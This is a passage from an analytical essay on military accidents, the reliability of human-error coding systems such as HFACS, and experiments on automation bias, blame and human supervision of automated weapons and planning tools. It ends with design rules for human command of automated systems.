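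Wickson's case shows how hard it is to apply. Mistaking fuel tanks for weapons looks like an honest error. Attacking without reporting to the command officer looks like a risky habit, since the Board's legal adviser said pilots may not have commonly made that report. Firing after one brief look, with no threat and no hurry, could be called reckless, but only if Wickson knew the helicopters might be friendly, and he seems to have been sure they were not.

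Reason recommended asking whether other people with the same training would have done the same. This test is useful when one person has behaved unusually, but it works badly when a whole unit has bad habits, because each member can say that the others would have acted the same way. If most F-15 pilots in the squadron would have attacked, Wickson would pass the test, and the test would not address the commanders who let the habit spread.

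Dekker argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it is drawn. In the pilots' case, their wing commander decided first. His position gave him knowledge of the job but also a stake in his wing's reputation. Sixteen months after the shootdown, the Air Force Chief of Staff reviewed largely the same facts and barred both pilots from flying duties for three years and three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least as long. He acted six days after a congressional hearing on the case, though the Air Force Secretary had asked for his review before the hearing. GAO found no evidence of improper influence over the original decisions, but the Defense Department would not let it interview the officers who had made them.

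An outside panel with published criteria would remove the wing commander's conflict of interest, but it would still need to know what the pilots had been thinking. A confidential safety investigation might have helped establish that. One had begun on the day of the shootdown, but the Air Force dropped it within hours, after the Defense Secretary ordered an investigation that allowed more public disclosure. The families could read the resulting report, but every witness spoke without the usual promise of confidentiality. Leveson and colleagues note that the pilots' first explanations differed significantly from the ones they gave a week later, when they faced possible prosecution.

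## What counting human error across hundreds of accidents shows

Reviewers have argued for years about the Black Hawk shootdown, partly because it was a single event. A count across many accidents ought to settle more, because a cause that appears in many reports is less likely to reflect one board's preferences. Such counts usually attribute most accidents to people. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, linked human error to 70 to 80 per cent of civil and military aviation accidents. For US naval aviation, O'Connor (2008), in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*, put the figure above 80 per cent. The way people produce these figures doesn't support reading them as the share of accidents that a machine would have avoided.

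### How a coder turns a report into categories

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for the US Navy. They objected that most accident databases were not based on a theory of error, which made it hard to choose remedies. HFACS sorts James Reason's active failures and latent conditions into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision, and organisational influences. The original has 19 categories. In 2005 the US services agreed to use a Defense Department version, which divides similar categories into much narrower "nanocodes". There were initially 147 of these.

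The current instructions are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022). A coder works out everything that caused the accident, then how the causes led to one another, and only then picks codes. Each code needs a written statement of the evidence for it, and there is no limit on how many codes one accident can have. A coder who applied version 8.0 to Charles Crumlett's death in Alaska might choose from these:

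| Level | Facts of the case | Codes that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | The chief retracted the launcher from the cockpit display | Procedure not followed correctly, or one of three codes for a known deviation |
| Precondition | The thumbs-up, the false belief about the "safe switch", the rarity of the job | Ineffective team resource management; controls and switches, or knowledge retention; lack of currency |
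| Supervision | Three of the six people were in training, and nobody had clear guidance on who was leading | Tasking people who lack experience; no clear written guidance |
| Organisation | Maintainers widely misunderstood the switch | Training programme issues |

The chief's use of the display counts as an error if he did not know the rule. It counts as a work-around if he knew the rule and thought his way was better, and as a routine deviation if the whole squadron did the same. Two careful coders could classify it differently without either misreading the report.

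### Where messages and automation bias end up

Most failed messages between people go under a single code, "ineffective team resource management". It covers unclear words and hand signals, information that nobody passed on, and juniors who were too intimidated to speak. Both the thumbs-up in Alaska and the AWACS crew's failure to tell the F-15 pilots over Iraq that their contact might be friendly would go under this code, although a clearer hand signal would have prevented only the Alaska accident. Faulty or limited radios have a separate code. The blocked instruction in the Washington collision could go under either code, because a pilot blocked it by pressing a radio switch that was working.

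The version that O'Connor tested had 12 codes for coordination, communication and planning, and version 8.0 has three. Fewer codes should help coders agree, but they also group together errors that need different remedies.

Automation bias is harder still to find. Version 8.0 lists over-reliance on automation as one possible reason for "inattention", alongside boredom and self-confidence. But the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado trusted what their screen showed, which is not ordinary inattention. A coder might instead choose the code for a hazardous automated system, which would attribute the same event to the machine's design rather than the operator's state of mind. Researchers therefore can't count ambiguous messages or cases of automation bias from the codes alone. They would have to reread the written statements behind the codes, which the services usually keep confidential.

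### Twenty years of drone accidents

Drones are a useful test because a person supervises the aircraft from a console. Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006), in *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, applied HFACS to 221 drone accidents across the US services over ten years. They found human causes in 133, or 60 per cent. Skill-based errors were more common in the Air Force, and violations were more common in the Army. This may be because the Air Force used qualified pilots and the Army mostly did not, but differences in the aircraft or in what each service's investigators looked for could also explain it.

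In *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) then examined 95 Predator accidents and lesser incidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2005, of which 48 involved the crew's actions. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds which variables tend to occur together, and identified four recurring combinations. Each linked one type of unsafe act to the conditions behind it. Two of these accounted for 57 per cent of the 48 cases and fitted crews who had misperceived their situation. Most of the accidents traced back to organisational factors and the technological environment. The latter category covers controls and displays, and would include the two-function lever in the Nogales crash.

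This is more useful than a percentage for human error because it gives a designer somewhere to start. But 48 cases is a small sample for this kind of analysis, and codes can also occur together because of the coder's habits. Someone who believes that poor displays cause misperception will tend to record both. Version 8.0 also links codes by requiring at least one individual precondition for every unsafe act, so if a later study found preconditions behind all unsafe acts, that result would only reflect the coding rule.

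These findings are now old, and the picture changed soon after them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a talk by Robert Nullmeyer, a psychologist assisting the Air Force Research Laboratory, who said that equipment problems had been the main factor in Predator accidents from 1997 to 2006, but that human error accounted for 83 per cent of more recent ones. He also said the accident rate was rising, mostly because of human error. That could not be inferred from the share alone, because the human share also rises when equipment failures become less frequent. A fleet with ten accidents from crew error and ten from equipment failure has a human share of 50 per cent. If engineers prevent eight of the equipment failures and the crews make the same mistakes as before, the human share rises to 10 in 12, or 83 per cent.

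*A Review of US Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accidents* (Kelley, Curry and Feltman, 2020) covered 288 Army accidents, none of them after 2015. Recent official totals sort accidents by severity. Air Force Safety Center data in *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) show 87 unmanned accidents in a decade in Class A, which covers the deadliest and most expensive accidents. For fiscal year 2023, Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024) reported 52 flight accidents and 21 ground accidents in the two costliest classes, nearly double the number of ground accidents in either of the previous two years. None of these totals gives a share for human error, but the Air Force Safety Center's *DoD HFACS 8.0 Intro* describes human factors as the leading cause of the Defense Department's accidents.

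### Why "human error caused most accidents" is weak evidence

The drone lost in the Mediterranean had shed its propeller. Its manufacturer suspected a retaining ring with a history of wear and failure, but the board president could not establish the cause because nobody could recover the wreckage. One researcher might count this as an equipment failure, and another might leave it out as undetermined. A third might count it as human error because someone had decided that the ring could stay in service for 3,000 flight hours, when it apparently failed at about half that. People design and maintain every machine, so if decisions by designers and managers count, nearly every accident involves human error and the percentage shows very little about operators.

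The reporting process also affects the totals. Sluss (2024), in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0*, notes that the Air Force's software won't accept the final message for most reports without an HFACS code. If that includes reports on purely mechanical failures, some of the human factors in the database were entered because the software required a code. The Defense Department also advises coders to consider which codes best support corrective action and to be willing to drop contentious ones. This is sensible advice for preventing accidents, but it means the totals partly reflect what boards thought they could fix and could agree on.

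Several codes can apply to one accident; the two experts in O'Connor's study gave 21 to one and 26 to another. A high figure for one cause therefore doesn't imply a low figure for the others. Human error and poor equipment design, for example, could each appear in 80 per cent of the same set of accidents.

A more serious gap is that the counts seldom include flights on which people made the same errors and nothing happened. Suppose that coders find a checklist error in 80 of 100 accidents. If crews make the same error on 80 per cent of safe flights, it has no association with accidents at all. If they make it on only 8 per cent of safe flights, then, since accidents are rare,

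risk with the error ÷ risk without it = (0.80 ÷ 0.08) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 0.92) ≈ 46.

The accident reports would look the same whether the error multiplies the risk by 46 or leaves it unchanged. Investigators would need records of ordinary flights to tell which is true.

Such records sometimes exist. A coder would naturally record the Army helicopter's height in the Washington collision as an error, but about half the flights in the NTSB's data for that stretch of the route had exceeded the same height limit. The comparison shows that the error was common, and that retraining this crew would have done little to stop the next crew from making it.

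Near-miss reports are usually the closest substitute for data on ordinary flights. The Defense Department recommends analysing near misses as rigorously as serious accidents, because the same latent failures are often present in both. In *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, collected ways to encourage these reports, such as building a culture of trust and making participation voluntary. CNA called these practices "promising" instead of "best" because testing them against data was outside the project's scope. Even a good reporting system would leave out errors that nobody noticed or wanted to admit, so near-miss reports can't fully replace data on ordinary flights.

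### Whether two coders would agree

A count is also only as good as the coding behind it, and simple percentages make coders look more consistent than they are. Suppose two people read 100 accident reports and each applies the code "communication failure" to 20 of them. They agree on 80 reports, 10 to which both applied the code and 70 to which neither did. If each had picked 20 reports at random, they would on average have agreed on

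0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.68, or 68 per cent.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that measures how far they got beyond chance, as a fraction of the distance they could have gone:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.6 marks substantial agreement, so 0.38 is poor for a system meant to guide spending. Both coders would still report communication failures in exactly 20 per cent of accidents, so nobody could tell from the totals that half the accidents on each coder's list were missing from the other's.

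O'Connor tested the military version on 123 naval aviators who were training as safety officers. Each coded one of two real accidents after two hours of practice with the system. Few codes were chosen by even half of the aviators, and none of those reached 0.6 on a similar measure of agreement. Two expert psychologists agreed that "communicating critical information" applied to both accidents, but only 47 per cent of the aviators chose it for one and 17 per cent for the other. The experts' consensus doesn't prove the aviators wrong, but the difference shows how much a total for communication failures depends on who does the coding. Overlapping definitions contributed to the disagreement. "Complacency", for example, could mean reduced attention due to "an attitude of overconfidence", and "overconfidence" was a separate code.

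Because real boards work as teams and have more evidence, O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system as used by simulated mishap boards*, gave each of 30 groups of trainee safety officers evidence from one of two accidents. Agreement between groups reached 50 per cent for 91 per cent of the codes they rejected, but for less than 15 per cent of the codes they selected. An overall score can hide this difference because it includes easy agreement on codes that plainly don't apply, such as altitude sickness in an accident at sea level. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system used by trained raters*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010) obtained a respectable average kappa of 0.75 from 22 officers, yet at least half of the officers agreed on only 22.5 per cent of the selected codes.

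Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, cited these studies in a letter arguing that the evidence did not support HFACS's reliability. He added that, for this reason, the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015. Shappell replied that the nanocodes were the services' own addition and "are not HFACS". He blamed the bad results on poor training and too many narrow codes, and thought it imprudent to abandon the framework when the services could have shortened the list of codes.

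The best support for his reply is *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), which Shappell and Wiegmann co-wrote. After a two-day workshop, 125 safety professionals sorted 95 causal factors into the 19 broad categories. Their answers were consistent with one another's and with their own two weeks later. So trained people can use the categories reliably when they are given the causes. An investigator has to find the causes first, and the House subcommittee, the NTSB and the Army disagreed about what caused the Washington collision. Broad categories don't guarantee agreement in the field, either. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* reported low consensus at the category level in military air traffic control, among both controllers and human factors specialists.

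A category broad enough for coders to apply consistently is probably too broad to distinguish a misread thumbs-up from a poor briefing. Mehringer (2023), in *Department of the Air Force transition to DoD HFACS 8.0 early April*, wrote that version 8.0 was meant to make coding more reliable, but all the tests described here used earlier versions.

### What pooled counts are good for

Pooled counts work best when the question is narrow and the same trained people code every report. A team that reads all the accident reports on one aircraft may notice that crews keep misreading the same display, as the Predator results suggested, and can then examine the display without needing an exact count. Analysts can also test a remedy by comparing counts per flight hour before and after it. A fall in the rate of misread displays after a new console arrives would be decent evidence that the console helped,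 if the definitions stayed the same, which they often don't. Sluss lists codes that version 8.0 merged, deleted or added, so a category that grew after the Air Force adopted that version in April 2023 may have grown because the list changed. Recoding a sample of older reports under both versions would show how much of the growth came from the new list.

Accident databases record the errors people made, but not the occasions when someone noticed a fault and corrected it, as the chief engineer did when he returned steering control to his ship's bridge. Replacing a person with a machine might prevent many of the errors, but also many of the corrections. Without records of both, an 80 per cent share for human error doesn't show whether the change would increase or reduce the number of accidents.

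## Experiments on trusting machines, judging mistakes and assigning blame

Accident databases leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. Experiments can include them, because a researcher can give many people the same task, vary one thing and count the errors in each group. But experiments are less realistic, because no lives are at stake and most participants are students or people recruited online. Some recent studies have used cadets and serving officers instead, which helps, but a cadet looking at pictures for ten seconds is still in a very different situation from a captain defending a ship.

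### Cadets and an unreliable adviser

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Everyone had a guide to three identifying features, such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures. They then did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each picture and some features hidden. After most first answers, an adviser offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They decided at random whether its advice was right.

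In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9 per cent. Those rates include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the civilians in this sample switched at similar rates for both.

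Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill is another possible explanation. During practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, which is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The difference remains when the model adjusts for practice scores, but a score based on five pictures is a rough measure of skill. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the test three years before the cadets.

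The study's other main result concerns algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45 per cent of rounds for both groups, which would make it far more common than automation bias. If so, commanders should worry more about good advice that people ignore. But the figure looks too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an algorithm, so the expected number of rounds with an algorithm's advice is

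236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524.

The published analysis includes 516 rounds. The researchers say they kept only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, but the total suggests that they also counted rounds in which it agreed. In those rounds, a cadet who kept the same answer was not rejecting the algorithm's advice. This problem does not affect the number of people who switched to a wrong answer, so the finding on automation bias is more reliable.

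Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation describes a less clear case, because one of the crew's displays had also shown a military reply.

The civilians came from the larger survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to about 9,000 adults. They changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the middle group knows enough to be impressed by AI but too little to recognise its limits.

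That is plausible, but they measured how often people switched, and a switch could either correct a mistake or cause one. The results at the top of the scale may also rest on few people, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Both experiments asked for the participant's own answer before giving any advice, so they measured how easily advice changes a judgement that someone has already made. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had no chance to make their own judgement beforehand, because the machine's symbol was the first thing they saw. A machine probably has more influence over people who have not yet formed a judgement.

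### Random advice about whom to kill

Advice had a much larger effect in a simulated drone mission described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first of two experiments, 135 people saw a series of eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot randomly agreed or disagreed, after which participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They had been reminded earlier that mistakes could kill children.

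The participants' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58 per cent of their answers, and their accuracy fell to 54 per cent. If they had chosen which answers to reverse at random, it would have fallen to

0.72 × 0.42 + 0.28 × 0.58 ≈ 0.46, or 46 per cent.

They did better than that because they were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. So they could still sometimes recognise bad advice, but they would have done far better to ignore the robot.

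Holbrook and colleagues fairly call this overtrust, but the participants had some reason to listen to the robot. If two equally accurate people judge independently and disagree, each is as likely to be right as the other. The participants wrongly assumed that the robot was about as accurate as they were, and they had no way to check. It told them it could make mistakes, but nobody told them its advice was random, and they never learned which answers had been right. The Patriot crew had a similar difficulty, because nobody had taught them how often their system raised a false alarm.

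### Advice from a familiar teammate

People might learn to judge an adviser better after working with it for months. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months in a command-and-control simulation with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose among five ways of dividing millions of deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. It then recommended protecting civilians at the soldiers' expense.

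After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. After the second, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer. The robot and the human seem to have had about the same influence, but with so few cadets, the results are also consistent with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because someone asked them again.

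The setting was closer to a command post than an online survey is, but the final question was unlike a real command decision. An officer can consult the law and rules of engagement, which forbid deliberately sacrificing civilians to save soldiers. The dilemma also has no agreed right answer, so the study can show that advice influenced people's answers but not that it misled them.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking how much they would trust imaginary AI systems with different features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It was 0.47 for systems that would kill the most civilians.

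These sensible preferences count against the claim that officers defer to machines uncritically. But the survey told the officers how precise each system was and how many civilians it would kill, information that the officers who approved the target at Minab did not have. One officer in the survey wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable, but that figure means little unless he knows how many of the objects the system examines are real targets.

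### When the machine plans better than its supervisors

How much people should rely on a machine also depends on how good they are without it. In September 2025 the US Air Force had American, Canadian and British operators plan a simulated battle in Las Vegas, with and without AI tools from seven teams. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 per cent of those plans were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable.

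The comparison overstates the software's advantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reported that the headline result came from the best of several tools, in a scenario that Air Force training does not usually cover. People would presumably do better on familiar work. Even so, the gap is so large that an operator who often overrode the best tool on instinct would usually have made the plan worse.

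Automated planning tools can also produce more plans than a person has time to check. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in an earlier experiment in the series, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to that of people. One tool's recommendations were 70 per cent valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. If 90 per cent of 6,000 plans are valid, 600 are not, and a person who spent one minute on each plan would need 100 hours to check them all. In practice a commander will see only the few plans that the software ranks highest, so the software will have ruled out most of the options before the commander chooses.

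Henley does not report how many of the invalid plans the operators noticed, so it is unclear whether their supervision worked. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so an operator who has seen 97 good plans may not check the next three closely.

Studies of doctors offer better evidence on this point, because the participants are qualified people doing their own jobs with current AI. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises several randomised trials. In one, giving doctors access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a trial from 2026, AI did improve doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together did not reliably beat the AI alone. In another experiment, deliberately biased AI recommendations made clinicians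 less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Target reviewers face the same kind of extra work if they can accept a record in a moment but must find new satellite pictures to challenge it.

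The form of the advice may also matter. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (De Carvalho, 2024) describes an older experiment by Crocoll and Coury in which people with an imperfect aid performed better when it gave them only information about the situation than when it recommended a decision. A recommendation saves time but leaves out the evidence that would show it to be wrong.

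### When the machine says nothing

These experiments all tested what people do when a machine gives them advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In the best-known test of such errors, in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that usually alerted them when an instrument needed attention, and others had only the instruments.

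Students with the aid responded to about 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with about 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them roughly two-thirds of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them showed otherwise. The students were not pilots and had little at stake, so the exact rates would not apply on a warship. But the aid was the only difference between the groups, so the difference in their response rates can be attributed to it.

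Reports that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence about Minab describe a similar error of omission. But the students could have caught every event by looking at the next instrument, whereas the analyst's remark about the school was in a separate system. Telling people to be more vigilant might have helped the students, but it would have done little for someone who could not see the contradictory evidence.

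### Repeating a message and understanding it

Fewer experiments have studied military messages than automation. In studies by Immanuel Barshi and Alice Healy, volunteers heard instructions like those from an air traffic controller, repeated them, and carried them out by moving through a grid on a screen. They made many more mistakes when a message contained more than three instructions. These results support keeping messages short, particularly for people who are busy with something else.

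A correct readback still shows only that the receiver heard the words. Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly (2002) asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud to convey one meaning, and then to guess whether a listener had understood. The speakers overestimated how often they had succeeded. The team chief in Alaska may have made the same mistake with his thumbs-up. A speaker who knows what he means finds it hard to notice that his words or gesture could mean something else, so he sees no reason to check.

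An AI agent that receives an ambiguous order could ask what it means. In *CLAMBER* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested language models on about 12,000 requests and found them poor at recognising ambiguity and at asking useful questions. Models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones. The study still shows what a military test would need to measure, including how often a model asks unnecessary questions and how often it fails to ask necessary ones.

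Suppose that 5 in every 100 orders are ambiguous, and that an agent asks about 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the clear ones. It will ask

5 × 0.9 = 4.5 useful questions and 95 × 0.1 = 9.5 unnecessary ones.

About two-thirds of the agent's questions would waste the commander's time. He might start approving whatever it proposed, just as people learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. If the agent questioned only 1 per cent of the clear orders, it would ask roughly one unnecessary question for every five useful ones, and the commander would have good reason to read them.

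### Judging a decision after its result

Investigators nearly always know the outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias. A related effect, outcome bias, makes people rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in 1988 with accounts of a surgeon who decided to operate. Participants knew the risk of death in advance, but they still rated the decision as worse if the patient died.

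Experts also judge the same care more harshly when the injury is worse. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases of patient injury. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. The task resembles an accident board's work, because specialists were judging a colleague's work from a written file.

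Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects findings of negligence. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter said yes. They told others that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and more than half found the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference, so telling a board to "avoid hindsight" probably achieves little.

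A bad outcome can still be legitimate evidence when investigators do not know how someone behaved. Suppose that one crew in ten is careless, and that careless crews have an accident on 1 flight in 100 and careful crews on 1 in 1,000. After an accident, the chance that the crew was careless rises from 10 per cent to

(0.1 × 0.01) ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 53 per cent.

That is a good reason to investigate the crew. But once investigators have established what the crew knew and did, the outcome adds nothing to a judgment of the crew's conduct. The anaesthetists had the same facts in both versions.

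The Navy's verdicts on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg do not fit the laboratory pattern, because the Navy was more lenient with the captain whose ship did far more harm. The verdicts show only that other influences can outweigh the bias, so the investigators may still have been subject to it.

Hiding the outcome from people judging a decision would work better than warning them about its influence. For Minab, an investigator could mix the record for the school with records of other flagged targets that turned out to be military. Targeting officers who did not know the case could then say which targets they would have approved. If nearly all of them approved the school, the fault would lie mainly in the records or the procedure. If most refused, the original approval would be much harder to defend. The method would be difficult to use for a famous accident, because the officers might recognise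 it.

### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people who supervise automated systems can be blamed for failures they had little control over. In her account, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

A person in a crumple zone unfairly takes the blame for a machine. This is almost the reverse of the "responsibility gap", an older worry that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns and acts for itself.

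Experiments give Elish's claim some support. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control. When only one of them made an error, people blamed that one more. When both made errors, people put less blame on the car than on the driver.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had, for instance, discriminated against loan applicants, but were not told which member was at fault. They gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. This held even when they imagined themselves as the human. The researchers think people see an AI as having little autonomy, and so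 hold the person responsible for the decision.

Two studies with military scenarios suggest the opposite. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets playing drone operators reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers, and described the pilot as either a person or an autonomous system.

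The cadets' answers may be consistent with the bank experiments. A person choosing whether to attack may feel that the AI shares the decision, while someone assigning blame after a disaster looks for a person who could have prevented it. If both are true, this is bad for command, because operators would feel less responsible when deciding than others would later hold them to be.

An AI agent's rank may affect how much people trust and blame it. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports the effect in its title from an experiment in which volunteers guided aircraft past enemy fire, though the sample was small, with only 32 participants.

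None of these experiments fully tests Elish's idea, because it concerns people with little control. The bank scenarios didn't make clear how much control the human had, so participants may have assumed it was a lot. A better test would describe the same accident in two versions, giving the supervisor ten seconds to intervene in one and ten minutes in the other. If participants blamed the supervisor much less in the ten-second version, publishing how little time real operators have would help protect them from blame, but it would not help if participants blamed both supervisors equally.

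The accident reports only partly fit the crumple zone. After the McCain collision, the Navy punished the helmsman and the captain but, as far as is known, nobody who had designed or chosen the console. That is close to what Elish describes, but the Navy also removed four admirals who were nowhere near the controls. In the Patriot case, US Central Command found no negligence by the crew, the people nearest the system, and instead blamed the British aircraft's faulty IFF.

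Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) argue in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* that liability in a military human-machine team should depend on how the person and the machine interacted in the particular case. In one of their examples, a pilot attacks a convoy carrying refugees because sensor drones have assessed it as a military target. They write that the presence of a human in the decision "is no safeguard against failure". To judge the pilot fairly, a court would need to know what the drones displayed, what else the pilot could see and how long the pilot had to decide.

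The Navy's simpler, traditional rule calls a captain's responsibility for his ship "absolute", whatever he personally did. Its advantage over judging each case by its details is that a captain knows in advance he will have to answer for the ship, so he has a strong reason to prepare. The rule is also fairer than it sounds when he has matching authority, including the authority to refuse equipment or delay a mission. Sanchez could choose the McCain's steering mode and the timing of the watch, but not the console. Under this rule, a supervisor of automated systems who can neither inspect the software nor refuse to use it would have absolute responsibility without matching authority.

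## Design rules for human command of automated systems, and the evidence for each

A person can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they have the means to control it. The accidents suggest six rules for the designers and commanders who have to provide those means. Most of the evidence is that a precaution would probably have helped in a particular case, which is weaker than evidence that the precaution reduces accidents overall. Nobody has tested all six rules together. Each rule also takes time or attention from people who may have little of either.

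### Confirm the object meant

When an order refers to something in the world, the receiver should identify that thing in a different way from the sender, because repeating the sender's description shows only that the receiver heard it. For example, if a controller describes a building, the aircrew should reply with its coordinates, and if the controller gives coordinates, the aircrew should describe what they see there.

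Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that a headquarters issues 1,000 orders and the receivers misunderstand 20 of them. If all 20 are mishearings and readback catches 80 per cent of mishearings,

20 × 0.20 = 4 misunderstandings remain.

Now suppose that only 10 of the 20 are mishearings, and that the other 10 come from words the two sides use differently. Readback catches eight of the mishearings and none of the others, so

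10 × 0.20 + 10 = 12 remain.

The same procedure now removes 40 per cent of misunderstandings instead of 80 per cent. A service that checked only whether crews repeated their orders correctly would not notice the drop.

If confirming the object caught 80 per cent of the 20 misunderstandings, whatever their source, four would remain, eight fewer than with readback. At ten extra seconds per order, this would add nearly three hours of talking, or about 21 minutes for each additional misunderstanding prevented. That is worth spending if a misunderstanding could destroy a hospital, but it is a long time to spend keeping a lorry from going to the wrong depot. The check therefore belongs on orders whose results are hard to undo, such as firing a weapon or moving machinery near people.

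The gunship's crew at Kunduz had the right coordinates and kept talking to the controller, but the crew and the controller meant different buildings. Exchanging coordinates would very probably have exposed the mismatch. The experiments on ambiguous sentences also suggest that speakers rarely notice the ambiguity unaided. But the experiments did not compare readback with confirming which object was meant, so the 80 per cent figure is a guess.

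Spoken checks also compete with other radio traffic for crews' attention. Wang and Pinto describe a widely used theory in which people have separate pools of attention for seeing and hearing, and for words and spatial information. Marking the target on a shared map would draw on different pools and so might interfere less, but crews would still need a spoken check for when the data link fails, as it did at Kunduz.

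The check fails when two people agree on an object but are both wrong about what it is. According to published accounts, everyone involved in the Minab strike meant the same building, so only better information about the building would have helped.

### Make transfers of control explicit and visible

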